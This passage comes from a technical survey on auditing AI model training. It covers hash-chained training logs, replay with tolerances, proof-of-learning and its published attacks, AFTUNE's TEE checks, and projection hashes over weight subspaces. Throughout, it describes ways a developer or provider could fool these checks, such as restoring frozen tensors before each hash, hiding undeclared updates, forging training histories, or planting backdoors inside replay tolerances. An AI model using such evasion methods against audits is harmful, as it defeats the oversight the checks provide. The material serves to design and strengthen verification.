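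### AuditableLLM

The most detailed measurements of a chained training log come from Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*. Their system records updates to a language model, including ones intended to make it forget particular data. They tested it with LoRA adapters, and its chain is

$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(\mu_t \,\|\, H(\Delta\theta_t) \,\|\, \tau_t)\big)$$

where $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change in the adapter's parameters, $\tau_t$ is the time, and $\mu_t$ is a description of the update, such as its type and the reason for it.

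The system hashes the change in the adapter, while the format above hashes the state. If an update changes nothing, the difference is all zeros, and an auditor can recognise its digest. But if one update moves a tensor and a later one moves it back, the log contains two unrelated digests, and an auditor can't tell from them that the tensor has returned to its old value. The records also contain no digest of the frozen base model, so an auditor who wanted to confirm that it stayed frozen would have to add one.

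Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to predict film ratings, using a single consumer graphics card and logging one record per step. Over 1,000 steps, logging increased the training time from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds, or by 3.4 milliseconds per step (5.7%). Hashing took almost all of this extra time. Each record was 611 bytes, or 153 after compression. The model's accuracy was 0.5524 with logging and 0.5539 without, a negligible difference.

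This overhead is for hashing an adapter, which typically has less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. Hashing all the weights at every step would add far more overhead, although parallel methods like Gan and Ghodsi's would reduce the difference.

To test the chain, Li and colleagues took a log of 1,000 records and ran 20 trials each of deleting a record, reordering records and corrupting a digest. The checking program detected the damage every time, in about 0.04 seconds.

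The perfect score implies that nobody recomputed the later digests after making the change. The published checking procedure starts from a trusted first value and confirms that each record contains the correct digest of the previous one. It doesn't compare the last digest with a copy held elsewhere, so a developer could alter a record and rebuild the rest of the chain, or cut records off the end, and still pass. Comparing the last digest with a published copy would catch both.

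Li and colleagues assume that the provider carries out updates honestly but may later try to hide some of them. They exclude the case of a provider who trains the model offline and then invents a complete, consistent log. They write that ruling out such a log would require something outside it, such as trusted timestamps, secure hardware or a check on the training computation itself.

### How often to record

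Recording more often leaves fewer gaps but slows training more. *Trusting What You Cannot See* tests a fine-tuning service on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Recording the parameters and optimizer state every 8 steps added 17% to the training time. Recording them every 16 steps, with the model divided into the same groups of layers, added 11%. Both figures include the time spent hashing some of the model's internal signals at every step, so logging only the weights should add less. With the longer interval, checking one block later took 122 seconds instead of 78, because an auditor had to recompute 16 steps at a time.

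The simplest choice is to hash the weights at a fixed interval. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the trainer do this every $k$ steps and store the digests in a Merkle tree. To examine a step, an auditor also needs the checkpoints, which are much larger than the digests. *SciCheck* saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and, after each epoch's commitment, deletes all except those the verifier has chosen to examine. This needs 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint until the end.

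Nagaraj suggests writing a record only when the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs have changed by more than a chosen amount. In a 500-step simulation, a frozen model produced no records, a slowly learning one produced 29, and a fast-learning one produced 128. This saves effort when the model changes little, but it works badly for protected tensors, whose stored bits are promised to stay the same, because those bits can change without moving the outputs past the threshold.

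Because the protected set has its own digest, a developer can hash it more often than the rest of the model. If the set is a few small layers, hashing it at every step may be practical even when hashing the whole state is not.

### What the records can miss

Suppose a developer records a hash of a protected tensor at steps 100 and 200. After step 100, the developer unfreezes the tensor, trains it for 99 steps, and copies the old values back before the next hash. The two digests match, but the rest of the model has been adapting to the altered tensor, so the finished model may differ from one in which the tensor stayed frozen. Hashing at every step makes this harder, but a dishonest script can still restore the old values just before each hash. Matching digests support the claim that the tensor had the same values each time the script hashed it, but they don't show that it never changed.

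The records also don't reveal an update that the developer leaves out. Between records 2 and 3 in the example above, the developer could run an extra update on undeclared data. Record 3 would contain the digest of the resulting state, and nobody could tell from the digest that the state should have been different. Numbering the records exposes a deleted record, but not an update that the developer never recorded. To find such an update, someone has to repeat the declared training from the state hashed in record 2 and check whether the result matches the digest in record 3.

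Updates made after the last record are much easier to catch, since the auditor can hash the delivered model and compare it with the last digest. The protocol in *SciCheck* lacks this step, and the paper points out that a scientist could commit to segments of one run and submit the model from another. It recommends checking that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last one ends at the submitted model, and both checks need only the digests.

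Honest mistakes can enter a chain too. If someone had chained the mislabelled Pythia files, every link would have been valid, because a chain preserves whatever goes into it. When Xun found the fault, the study voided the affected manifests, made new ones from a healthy version and noted the incident in its audit ledger. Corrections to a hash chain must also be added as new records, because editing an old record would break every later link.

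The auditor also needs to check the starting state, because if a developer alters a protected tensor before making record 0, every later digest will match the altered version. *Training Witnesses* makes no claim about the initial state and assumes that the verifier can inspect it directly. If training starts from a public model, the auditor can download that model and compute the first digest independently. If training starts from random numbers, the developer and auditor can agree in advance on the seed and the program that generate them.

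Even if the starting point is correct, a developer can still invent the later states, because random numbers have valid digests too. Xu and colleagues therefore claim that their ledger protects the integrity of the record, but leave open whether the training took place as described. Nagaraj concludes more generally that records supplied by a model's owner can narrow the scope of direct inspection but can't replace it.

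## Can hashes show that an update was computed as declared?

Hashes alone can't show this. They support the claim that nobody has altered the stored states since the developer committed to them. It is a separate claim that the declared training step turns the first state into the second. To test it, an auditor usually relies on replay, which means loading the first state, repeating the declared step and comparing the result with the second state. (Zero-knowledge proofs can support the same claim without a replay, but at a much higher computing cost.)

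### When replay is unnecessary

An auditor who holds the checkpoints from before and after training can compare the protected tensors directly. This requires no training data or GPU. For a 7-billion-parameter model in bf16, the auditor reads two 14 GB files. Unlike a pair of digests, the comparison shows which values changed and by how much. An auditor who has only the later checkpoint can hash its protected tensors and compare the result with a digest from a trusted copy of the starting model.

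That is enough to check a promise that certain tensors will have the same values at the end of the run as at the start. Replay is needed when the promise covers how the developer trains the rest of the model, or what happens between the checkpoints. Replaying the declared steps would expose a developer who had temporarily unfrozen a protected tensor or run an extra update on undeclared data, the tricks described earlier.

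### The 2020 hash-tree proposal

In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) proposed putting everything needed to repeat a training run into a hash tree and signing its root. The tree covers the model's architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and its settings, the random seeds, the initial weights, a digest of every training example, and the order of the examples during training. A verifier checks the signature and the digests, repeats the whole run, and compares the final weights with the developer's. Repeating the run takes about as much computing as the original and requires all the training data.

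Berghoff also describes a version that requires less computation. The developer adds intermediate checkpoints to the tree, and the verifier chooses some of the transitions between them to repeat. For each one, the verifier uses the tree to confirm that both checkpoints and the list of examples belong under the signed root, then repeats the training steps. The developer has to reveal only the data for the chosen transitions. The main burden is storage. For a model with about 134 million 32-bit parameters, Berghoff estimates up to 1 GB per checkpoint including its part of the tree, or 2 GB if the optimizer keeps extra numbers for each weight.

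The developer can also lie about how many steps a transition contains. For example, the developer could record the usual number of steps for one transition but run many more, with a large amount of poisoned data. Repeating that transition would expose the lie, but it is only one of perhaps thousands. A verifier could favour transitions in which the weights changed unusually much, but the developer could then falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change over several transitions.

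Even a complete replay shows only that training on the declared data produces the declared model. The replay still succeeds if those data are poisoned, so somebody has to examine the data as well.

### The chance of catching a bad step

Suppose that a developer falsifies $k$ steps and an auditor checks each step independently with probability $p$. A bad step escapes with probability $1-p$. All $k$ escape with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of catching at least one is

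$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the auditor checks 1% of steps, they catch a single bad step with probability 0.01 and at least one of 100 bad steps with probability 0.63. For a probability of at least 0.99, the number of bad steps $k$ must satisfy $0.99^k \le 0.01$, which gives $k \ge \ln 0.01 / \ln 0.99 \approx 458.2$, or 459 bad steps.

| Bad steps | 1% checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
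| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Needed for 0.99 | 459 | 90 | 44 |

Spot checks are likely to catch a developer who deviates from the declared computation throughout a run, but unlikely to catch one who needs to falsify only a few steps. In Berghoff's example, a verifier checks 50 of 2,500 transitions, and an attacker who has falsified five escapes detection about 90% of the time.

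If the auditor checks blocks of steps, $k$ is the number of bad blocks. A hundred consecutive bad steps can fit into seven blocks of 16, and checking 1% of the blocks would catch them with probability of only 0.07. The formula also assumes the developer can't predict which steps the auditor will choose, and that a replay always exposes a bad step. The second assumption is harder to satisfy, because honest replays don't always give the same result.

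### Why honest replays differ

Honest replays can differ because rounding makes the order of additions matter. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order in fp32 and rounding the total to fp16 gives 23.390625. Adding 0.2 before the second number gives 23.375. The two fp32 totals differ only in the last bit, but they round to neighboring fp16 values.

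A graphics processor (GPU) splits each large sum among thousands of threads. Different GPU models have different numbers of computing units, so they divide the work differently. Some programs also let each thread add its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so small delays in reading memory can change the order from run to run. *DASH* (2026), a method for faster deterministic training, measured the effect in attention, the operation that lets a language model relate tokens to one another. Repeating the same backward pass, the step that computes gradients, changed the gradients by about 0.0001 with ordinary code and not at all with deterministic code.

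These differences build up because each step starts from the result of the previous one. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier, then replayed its training with the same data, batches and starting weights. They measured how far the replayed weights were from the originals, as a percentage of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. This error was about 0.1% after one step and about 96% after the full 200 epochs, so the replay ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the final error to 57%, but slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. For a second, larger classifier, those settings didn't reduce the error.

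### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues concluded that a verifier should replay short segments, each from a recorded checkpoint, and accept small errors. In their scheme, proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights every $k$ steps, along with the settings, the batches and a signature of the data. The verifier starts from the recorded weights $W_t$, repeats $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts the segment if

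$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance such as L2 and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The verifier has to choose $\delta$ to be larger than the honest replay error and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

The scheme was meant to settle disputes over ownership. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a training history, and Jia and colleagues argued that this would take at least as much computing as training the model. Their verifier saves work by checking only the largest updates in each epoch, since they expected invented histories to contain unusually large jumps. The verifier also tests whether the initial weights look random. Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were the initial ones.

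Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include most of the scheme's original developers, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that inventing a training history can take much less computation than training. They first examined an attack by Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacker picks a series of checkpoints so close together that each lies within the tolerance of the next, then alters the training data so that the updates are close to zero. Replaying a segment hardly changes the weights, so the result is close enough to the next checkpoint to pass. Fang and colleagues found that this attack worked only with loose settings, such as replaying 100 steps with a tolerance of 0.1, and that a verifier could stop it by choosing shorter segments.

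Their own attacks worked across different settings and took a fraction as much computation. They also showed that checking only the largest updates lets an attacker choose which updates the verifier sees. An attacker who knows the rule can supply a few large, honest updates and keep the false ones small. If the verifier instead selects updates at random after the developer has committed to the record, the attacker can't control which ones are checked.

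Choosing a good tolerance is harder. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody understands training noise well enough to set a tolerance that provably separates honest replays from invented ones. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), making proof-of-learning resist such attacks was still an open problem.

### Two repairs

An auditor checking what data a developer used also faces a different opponent from the one in an ownership dispute. A model thief wants to save computing, while a developer hiding its data may be willing to use more computing on a false history than on the real run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes checks designed for this opponent. The developer has to commit in advance to the random seed and fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so it can't choose a convenient starting point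 or rearrange the batches to steer the model towards weights it already has.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes much less computation than replay. Just after training on an example, a model has usually improved more on that example than on unseen data. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, this effect was largest, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after the example. A verifier can therefore test a sample of the declared examples from every segment and replay only the segments that look suspicious. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. They are not provably secure and are likely to miss a few secret examples in a large dataset.

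*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* instead makes the replay exact. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences between GPUs. A few values fall so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer logs its rounding choices, and the auditor copies them for these values.

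The method gave identical weights on three types of GPU for a 23-million-parameter image model and a 117-million-parameter language model. Compared with ordinary training, training with the method took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for the language model took about 20 MB per step, although the auditor used only about 20 of its entries at each step. A dishonest trainer could choose how some values were rounded to favour one result over another, but could reach only models that honest training might have produced with different rounding.

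Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. The trainer and the auditor can compare Merkle trees of their checkpoints to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then has to repeat only the training segment that leads to that checkpoint.

### AFTUNE

A company that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a proprietary model usually can't see the weights, so it can't replay the training itself. The AFTUNE system, from *Trusting What You Cannot See*, runs the replay on the provider's side in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of what code it ran. The TEE in the experiments had only 16 GB of memory, too little for a large model and its optimizer state, so AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, such as four neighbouring layers over eight consecutive steps.

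In each training step, data passes forward through the layers as activations, the numbers that one layer hands to the next. Gradients then pass backward from the last layer to the first. The calculation inside a block depends only on what enters it, so the provider records only the states at its edges:

| State | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Between groups of layers | Every step |
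| Gradients | Between groups of layers | Every step |
| Parameters and optimizer state | Every layer | Between groups of steps |

Each block's output is the next block's input, so the provider needs to store and hash each state only once. Training pauses while the GPU computes the hashes, so AFTUNE uses the parallel chunk hashing described earlier, with 4,096 numbers per chunk for Qwen3-14B. The provider sends each tensor's digest to the client.

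After training, the client chooses a block, and the TEE checks it as follows:

1. Load the block's starting parameters and optimizer state, and check their digests.
2. For each step, load the recorded activations and gradients at the block's edges, and check their digests.
3. Run the data forward through the layers, and compare the output with the recorded activations.
4. Run the gradients backward, and compare the result with the recorded gradients.
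5. Apply the optimizer, and compare the updated parameters and optimizer state with the record.

The digests have to match exactly, while the recomputed numbers only have to fall within a tolerance. The client learns whether the block passed but never sees the weights.

The provider computes these digests itself, so on their own they prove nothing about a block's inputs. Those inputs are the outputs of neighbouring blocks: activations from earlier layers, gradients from later layers, and parameters from earlier steps. These links lead back to the training data, which the client can hash, and the base model, whose digest the provider must publish before signing the contract. Checking every block connects the whole calculation to these two starting points, but if the client checks only a sample, some links go unchecked and it has to rely on the chance that it would have caught cheating there.

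The table shows the costs of fine-tuning on 2,048 examples with the SGD optimizer.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Stored data | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
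| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

Storage may be a bigger obstacle than time. The 206 GB for Qwen3-14B covers only about two minutes of training, so a run 50 times as long would need about 10 terabytes. These figures are for a provider that keeps the parameters from only every eighth group of steps and recreates the others by repeating the training. The recreated parameters have to match their digests exactly, so this works only if the provider's hardware and software give the same bits every time. Layers that can't be reproduced exactly need a saved copy for every group of steps. With AdamW, which keeps more state than SGD, the extra training time for Llama with 4 × 8 blocks rises from 21% to 33%.

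Checking the whole run would take about 1 hour and 43 minutes on one TEE, compared with 76 seconds for the training. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and this run has 128 steps, which makes 128 blocks of 4 × 8, and each block takes 48 seconds to check. Several TEEs can share the work, but most clients would probably check a sample.

In the paper's example, 100 of 1,000 blocks are bad, and checking ten blocks gives a 65% chance of detection. The formula above gives 63% for a 1% checking rate because it assumes each block is selected independently, so the number of checks can vary, whereas AFTUNE's client checks exactly ten different blocks.

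The client can sometimes catch more by choosing which blocks to check than by sampling them at random. If the provider poisoned a tenth of the examples in the Llama run and packed them into as few steps as possible, checking 20% of all blocks at random would catch this only 36% of the time. Checking 10% of all blocks, all at the input, where the poisoned data enter, would catch it 98% of the time. Altering the parameters in a single block is harder to catch, since even checking half the blocks gives only a 50% chance. The client should also wait until training ends to start checking, or the provider could learn which blocks the client tends to choose.

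### What a tolerance permits

A replay with a tolerance accepts any recorded result close enough to the recomputed one, including a result that somebody has altered slightly on purpose. AFTUNE tested whether this leaves room for an attack by searching for the smallest change to a model's parameters that would plant a backdoor or force a chosen wrong answer on a single example. The changes it found were orders of magnitude larger than the replay errors, even in bf16.

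A provider answering a query with the finished model could change the answer by altering activations partway through. In bf16, the alterations needed were often about as small as the errors in an honest replay, so no tolerance could separate the two. Using fp32 made the replay errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the developers recommend it as the minimum precision for checking answers.

The parameter test measured one change at a time, but a provider might add a tiny change in the same direction at the end of every group of steps. Each replay starts from the recorded parameters, which already include the earlier changes, so it tests only the latest one. A thousand changes that each pass could together move the model up to a thousand times the tolerance, though later training might undo some of this. The same problem can arise with distance-based fingerprints such as the one in *Training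 Witnesses*.

Protected tensors don't need a tolerance. A correctly frozen tensor receives no updates, so its stored bits should stay the same whatever order the GPU uses for its sums. An auditor who replays the rest of the model approximately should still compare the protected tensors exactly, because a tolerance could let a small change pass as rounding error.

### Exact replay

If software fixes the order of every addition, an honest replay gives the same bits as the original. The verifier can then hash the result and check that the hash exactly matches the recorded digest. For this comparison, the developer needs to keep only the digest of each segment's final state.

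Checking training requires software that gives the same result whenever it repeats the same batch. Checking a model's answers to users is harder, because a provider usually processes several requests together, and the batch size can affect the order in which numbers are added. An auditor who replays one request alone may therefore get different bits. Software whose results don't depend on the batch size is called "batch-invariant".

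Batch-invariant software often runs more slowly because it can't use the fastest order for each batch. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. The loss can be larger in a complete system. In a test described in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but its throughput fell by about 61.5%. Developers of the serving program SGLang later reduced the loss to about 34%. Another project, LLM-42, enforces exact results only for requests that need them, so the slowdown depends on how many do.

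Splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes the order of the additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that adds partial results in the same tree order however many GPUs share the work. The method was meant to make the software that generates text during reinforcement learning compute bit-for-bit the same results as the software that trains on that text.

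At least one large developer says it already trains this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its software is deterministic and batch-invariant throughout training and inference, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek built the software this way mainly for debugging and stable training, but an auditor could use the same properties.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) combines exact training with hashes of the model's state so that outsiders can audit the run, but with a much larger slowdown. On one machine, training used 3.3% of the hardware's peak computing capacity, about a tenth of what optimized software without exact reproducibility achieved. On six machines, the gap narrowed to about fivefold, partly because a slow network also slowed the optimized software.

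The large difference between these overheads suggests that they depend heavily on how well engineers optimize the software. Exact replay may also require the auditor to have the same type of hardware as the developer. *CertiSum* (2026) aims to remove that requirement for training in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format, by producing identical bits across different platforms and ways of dividing the work. Until such methods are common, developers should record the GPU type, the software versions and how they split the model, so that an auditor can rule these out as causes of a mismatch.

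## Can a hash protect a linear subspace of the weights?

Hashing the projection of the weights onto a linear subspace can detect changes within that subspace. This is less reliable than hashing selected parameters because computing the projection involves rounding. It also can't detect changes orthogonal to the subspace, so two very different models can have the same digest.

### Projecting the weights

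A weight matrix $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. We specify a subspace by choosing $l$ directions, each a list of $n$ numbers, and making them the columns of a matrix $Q$. The columns should be orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The product $WQ$, called a projection here, has $m$ rows and $l$ columns. Each row gives the components of the corresponding row of $W$ along the chosen directions. The auditor hashes $WQ$ instead of $W$ before and after training.

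If training changes $W$ by an amount $D$, the new projection is

$$(W + D)Q = WQ + DQ$$

The projection therefore stays the same exactly when $DQ = 0$. Such a change is invisible to the projection hash, however large it is.

For example, suppose $W$ has a single row, $w = (3, 1)$, and $Q$ has a single column, the diagonal direction $q = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projection is $(3 + 1)/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.828. If training changes the row to $(2, 2)$, the projection is $(2 + 2)/\sqrt{2}$, the same number, because the change, $(-1, 1)$, is at right angles to $q$. Both weights have changed, so a hash of their bytes would differ, but the hash of the projection still matches.

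This is the right result if the developer promised only to keep the diagonal component fixed, but it doesn't show that the row is unchanged. In a matrix with 4,096 columns and 41 protected directions, each row can still change freely in the other 4,055 directions.

When the protected set consists of whole columns of $W$, each column of $Q$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so $WQ$ copies the chosen columns without rounding. For other directions, the auditor has to hash calculated numbers, which may be rounded.

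### How rounding breaks a projection hash

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the row $(65504, 1, -65504, 1)$ by the direction $(1, 0.001, 1, 0.001)$ in fp16. The correct answer is about 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 GPU gives 0.0020, but its L40S gives 0. If the product were hashed, an auditor using an L40S would therefore get a different digest from a developer using an A100, even with identical weights. Hashing the bytes of the four weights would give the same digest on both machines.

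Rounding can also change the weights themselves. Suppose an update to the row $(3, 1)$ subtracts 0.005 from the first weight and adds 0.005 to the second, which should preserve their sum. In bf16, 2.995 rounds back to 3, while 1.005 rounds up to 1.0078125, so the stored weights add up to 4.0078125 instead of 4. Even if the sum is computed exactly, its digest will change, although the drift is tiny and the developer tried to keep the promise.

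Rounding the projected numbers into bins before hashing them removes most small errors, but an error that pushes a number across a bin edge can still change the digest. For example, if numbers between 2.75 and 2.85 become 2.8, then 2.8499 becomes 2.8 and 2.8501 becomes 2.9, though they differ by only 0.0002. Shifting the bins doesn't solve this because other numbers can fall near the new edges.

Wider bins make this rarer, but a large matrix has so many projected numbers that some will almost certainly be near an edge. If two honest calculations differ by $e$ and the bins have width $b$, a number at a random position in its bin has about an $e/b$ chance of landing in a different bin. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 41 protected directions has 167,936 projected numbers. With $e = 10^{-8}$ and $b = 10^{-5}$, about 168 of them would change bins, and any one of those changes would change the digest.

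The bins would have to be about 0.17 wide to reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 1%. If the weights are typically around 0.02, the projected numbers are usually about that size too. Nearly all of them would fall into the same bin, so the hash would detect almost nothing.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the auditor handles the same problem during training by copying the rounding choices that the trainer logged. Coarser rounding left the auditor fewer choices to copy, and none at 27 bits or below for the two models tested. Wide bins may therefore work for a particular model, but the next value could still fall near an edge.

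Exact arithmetic is a better solution. The auditor can use directions with whole-number entries, such as $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Every finite floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, so software can add the weights exactly, in any order. The weights $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ both give exactly 4. This is slower than ordinary GPU arithmetic, but it may be fast enough for occasional checks.

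Another solution is to reproduce the GPU's rounding. Badash and colleagues tested how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, order their additions and round the results. They then wrote a program that performs the same operations on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPU's bit for bit in their tests, which covered three generations of GPU and products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. A developer could therefore compute $WQ$ quickly on a supported GPU, and an auditor who knows which GPU the developer used could check the digest on an ordinary processor.

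Neither solution helps when rounding has changed the stored weights. To allow for rounding, the auditor needs either the projected numbers themselves, to compare within a tolerance, or a proof that the drift stays within a stated bound.

### Directions chosen for their meaning

Some existing training methods keep updates out of chosen directions. Researchers developed them to preserve skills in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another. Training on a new task often damages the model's performance on earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

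*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) describes a training method that stores the gradients of the model's outputs on examples from old tasks. These gradients are the directions in weight space that change those outputs fastest. When the model learns a new task, the method subtracts the part of each new gradient that lies along the stored directions. If the remaining update is small, it hardly changes the old outputs.

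A model trained with this method on five versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, got 79.5% on the first version afterward, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training. A model trained on all five together got 93.2%. The method reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it, partly because the stored gradients become less accurate as the weights move. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to protect a language model's general abilities during safety training. Its condition for preserving an ability is also first-order, so it holds only approximately, for small updates.

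*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) describes a method for protecting a linear subspace of the weights, which an auditor could check with a projection hash. The method relies on the fact that, for a single example, the gradient of a fully connected layer is $\delta x^T$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the error signal from the next layer. The gradient therefore lies in the direction of the input.

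After each task, the method collects a layer's inputs from a sample of the training data. It then uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by their importance, to find a few orthonormal directions that capture most of these inputs. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $M$, the method replaces each new gradient $G$ with

$$G' = G - GMM^T$$

Since the columns of $M$ are orthonormal, $M^TM = I$ and

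$$G'M = GM - GMM^TM = GM - GM = 0$$

A plain gradient step therefore leaves $WM$ unchanged. We can write any old input in the protected subspace as $x = Ma$, where $a$ is a list of numbers, so the layer's response to it, $Wx = WMa$, is also unchanged. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a series of updates. A matching digest of $WM$ would show that the layer still responds the same way to any input in the protected subspace. Its response to inputs that are only partly in the subspace may change.

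The proof assumes plain gradient steps and exact arithmetic. Weight decay shrinks $W$, and therefore $WM$. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so an update that would have left $WM$ unchanged can change it. In the diagonal example, if Adam halved the second entry of the update $(-1, 1)$, the update would become $(-1, 0.5)$ and change the sum. To keep $WM$ fixed, a developer would have to apply the projection to the optimizer's finished update, and rounding could still make the stored result slightly off.

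The auditor also needs to know exactly which quantity the method preserves. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, fine-tuned two language models, T5-Large and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They apply SVD to each weight matrix itself and protect the directions with the largest singular values, on the assumption that these contain the most important knowledge. Their gradient is

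$$G' = G - UU^TGVV^T$$

where the columns of $V$ are the protected input directions and those of $U$ are the protected output directions. This gives $U^TG'V = 0$, but $G'V$ is usually not zero. Hashing $WV$ could therefore cause a false alarm even if the method worked perfectly. The quantity to check is $U^TWV$.

The method also recomputes $U$ and $V$ before each task. The number of directions it protects in a layer depends on how similar the layer's inputs and outputs are on a sample of data, which *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) calls a "probing corpus". An auditor without those data can't check that number, so the developer should at least commit to $U$ and $V$ before each stage of training.

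Protecting more directions leaves the model less room to learn. *LibContinual* (2025) reports this limitation in the method of Saha and colleagues and in a related one. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), such methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs of the old and new tasks overlap substantially. In that case, much of the change the new task requires lies in the protected directions.

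### Random directions

An auditor who only wants to detect changes can choose the directions at random. Keeping $WQ$ fixed for a random $Q$ doesn't preserve any particular skill, but a non-zero change $D$ made without knowing $Q$ will almost certainly alter $WQ$. In exact arithmetic, the probability that $DQ = 0$ for such a $D$ is zero.

This protection fails if the person making the change knows $Q$, because invisible changes always exist when $l$ is less than $n$. Keeping $Q$ secret is difficult when the developer has to compute the projection. An auditor could choose $Q$ after receiving both sets of weights, but could then compare the weights directly.

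Even when everyone knows $Q$, random directions rule out invisible changes that affect only a few weights in a row. If any $l$ rows of $Q$ are linearly independent, an invisible change to a row of $W$ must alter at least $l + 1$ of its entries. (Rows are linearly independent if the only way to combine them to get zero is to multiply each of them by zero.)

To prove this, let $d$ be the change to one row of $W$, with entries $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and let $q_i$ be the $i$-th row of $Q$. Then

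$$dQ = d_1q_1 + d_2q_2 + \dots + d_nq_n$$

Suppose that an invisible $d$ has between 1 and $l$ non-zero entries. Since $d$ is invisible, this sum is zero. Dropping the zero terms leaves a combination of at most $l$ rows of $Q$, all with non-zero multipliers, that adds up to zero, so those rows are linearly dependent. This is a contradiction, because any $l$ rows of $Q$ are independent, and so is any smaller group of them. An invisible change must therefore alter at least $l + 1$ entries if it alters any.

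The diagonal example has $l = 1$, so an invisible change must alter at least two weights, as $(-1, 1)$ does. A random $Q$ meets the condition with probability 1 in exact arithmetic. A $Q$ that selects individual parameters does not meet it, because its rows for the other parameters are all zeros, so a change to just one of those parameters is invisible.

The result sets a minimum number of altered weights but does not limit how much they change or what effect the changes have. It is most useful alongside another check whose chance of catching a change rises with the number of weights altered.

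### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma combine random projections with replay. Their system records every update in a training run so that outsiders can check what data the trainer used without repeating the run.

The software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix $Q$, whose number of columns is a chosen fraction of the weight matrix's width. The result is called a sketch. The software hashes the sketch together with the training step and the weight matrix's position in the model, then combines this hash with the digest of the matrices before it. The final digest covers the sketches of all the weight matrices. Because the hash includes the step number, the digest changes at every step even if the weights don't. An auditor who wants to check that a matrix stayed frozen would need a separate digest without the step number.

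For each update, the software does the following:

1. Before the update, it records the digest of the sketch and hashes of the optimizer's state and the batch of data. It also records short hashes of overlapping passages, so that a verifier can later search for a particular text.
2. It runs the update and records the new sketch digest and optimizer hash.
3. It computes a pseudo-random number from the record so far, which decides whether to check this update. In the main tests, it checked 1% of updates.
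4. If it selects the update, it repeats the calculation with the declared program. It compares the new sketch, the optimizer's full state and one randomly chosen parameter with the originals.

The records form a signed hash chain. The software uses each signing key for only one record, then replaces it. The random number depends on the result of the update, so the trainer has to commit to that result before learning whether the software will check it.

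The first record contains digests of the starting state and the update program. When the trainer releases a checkpoint, the software also records an ordinary hash of all its weights, along with some randomly selected values. A verifier checks the signatures, the links between records, the random selection and the released checkpoint. The trainer's machine has already done the replay, so the verifier needs much less computing power but has to trust the software that ran it.

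### What the system has to trust

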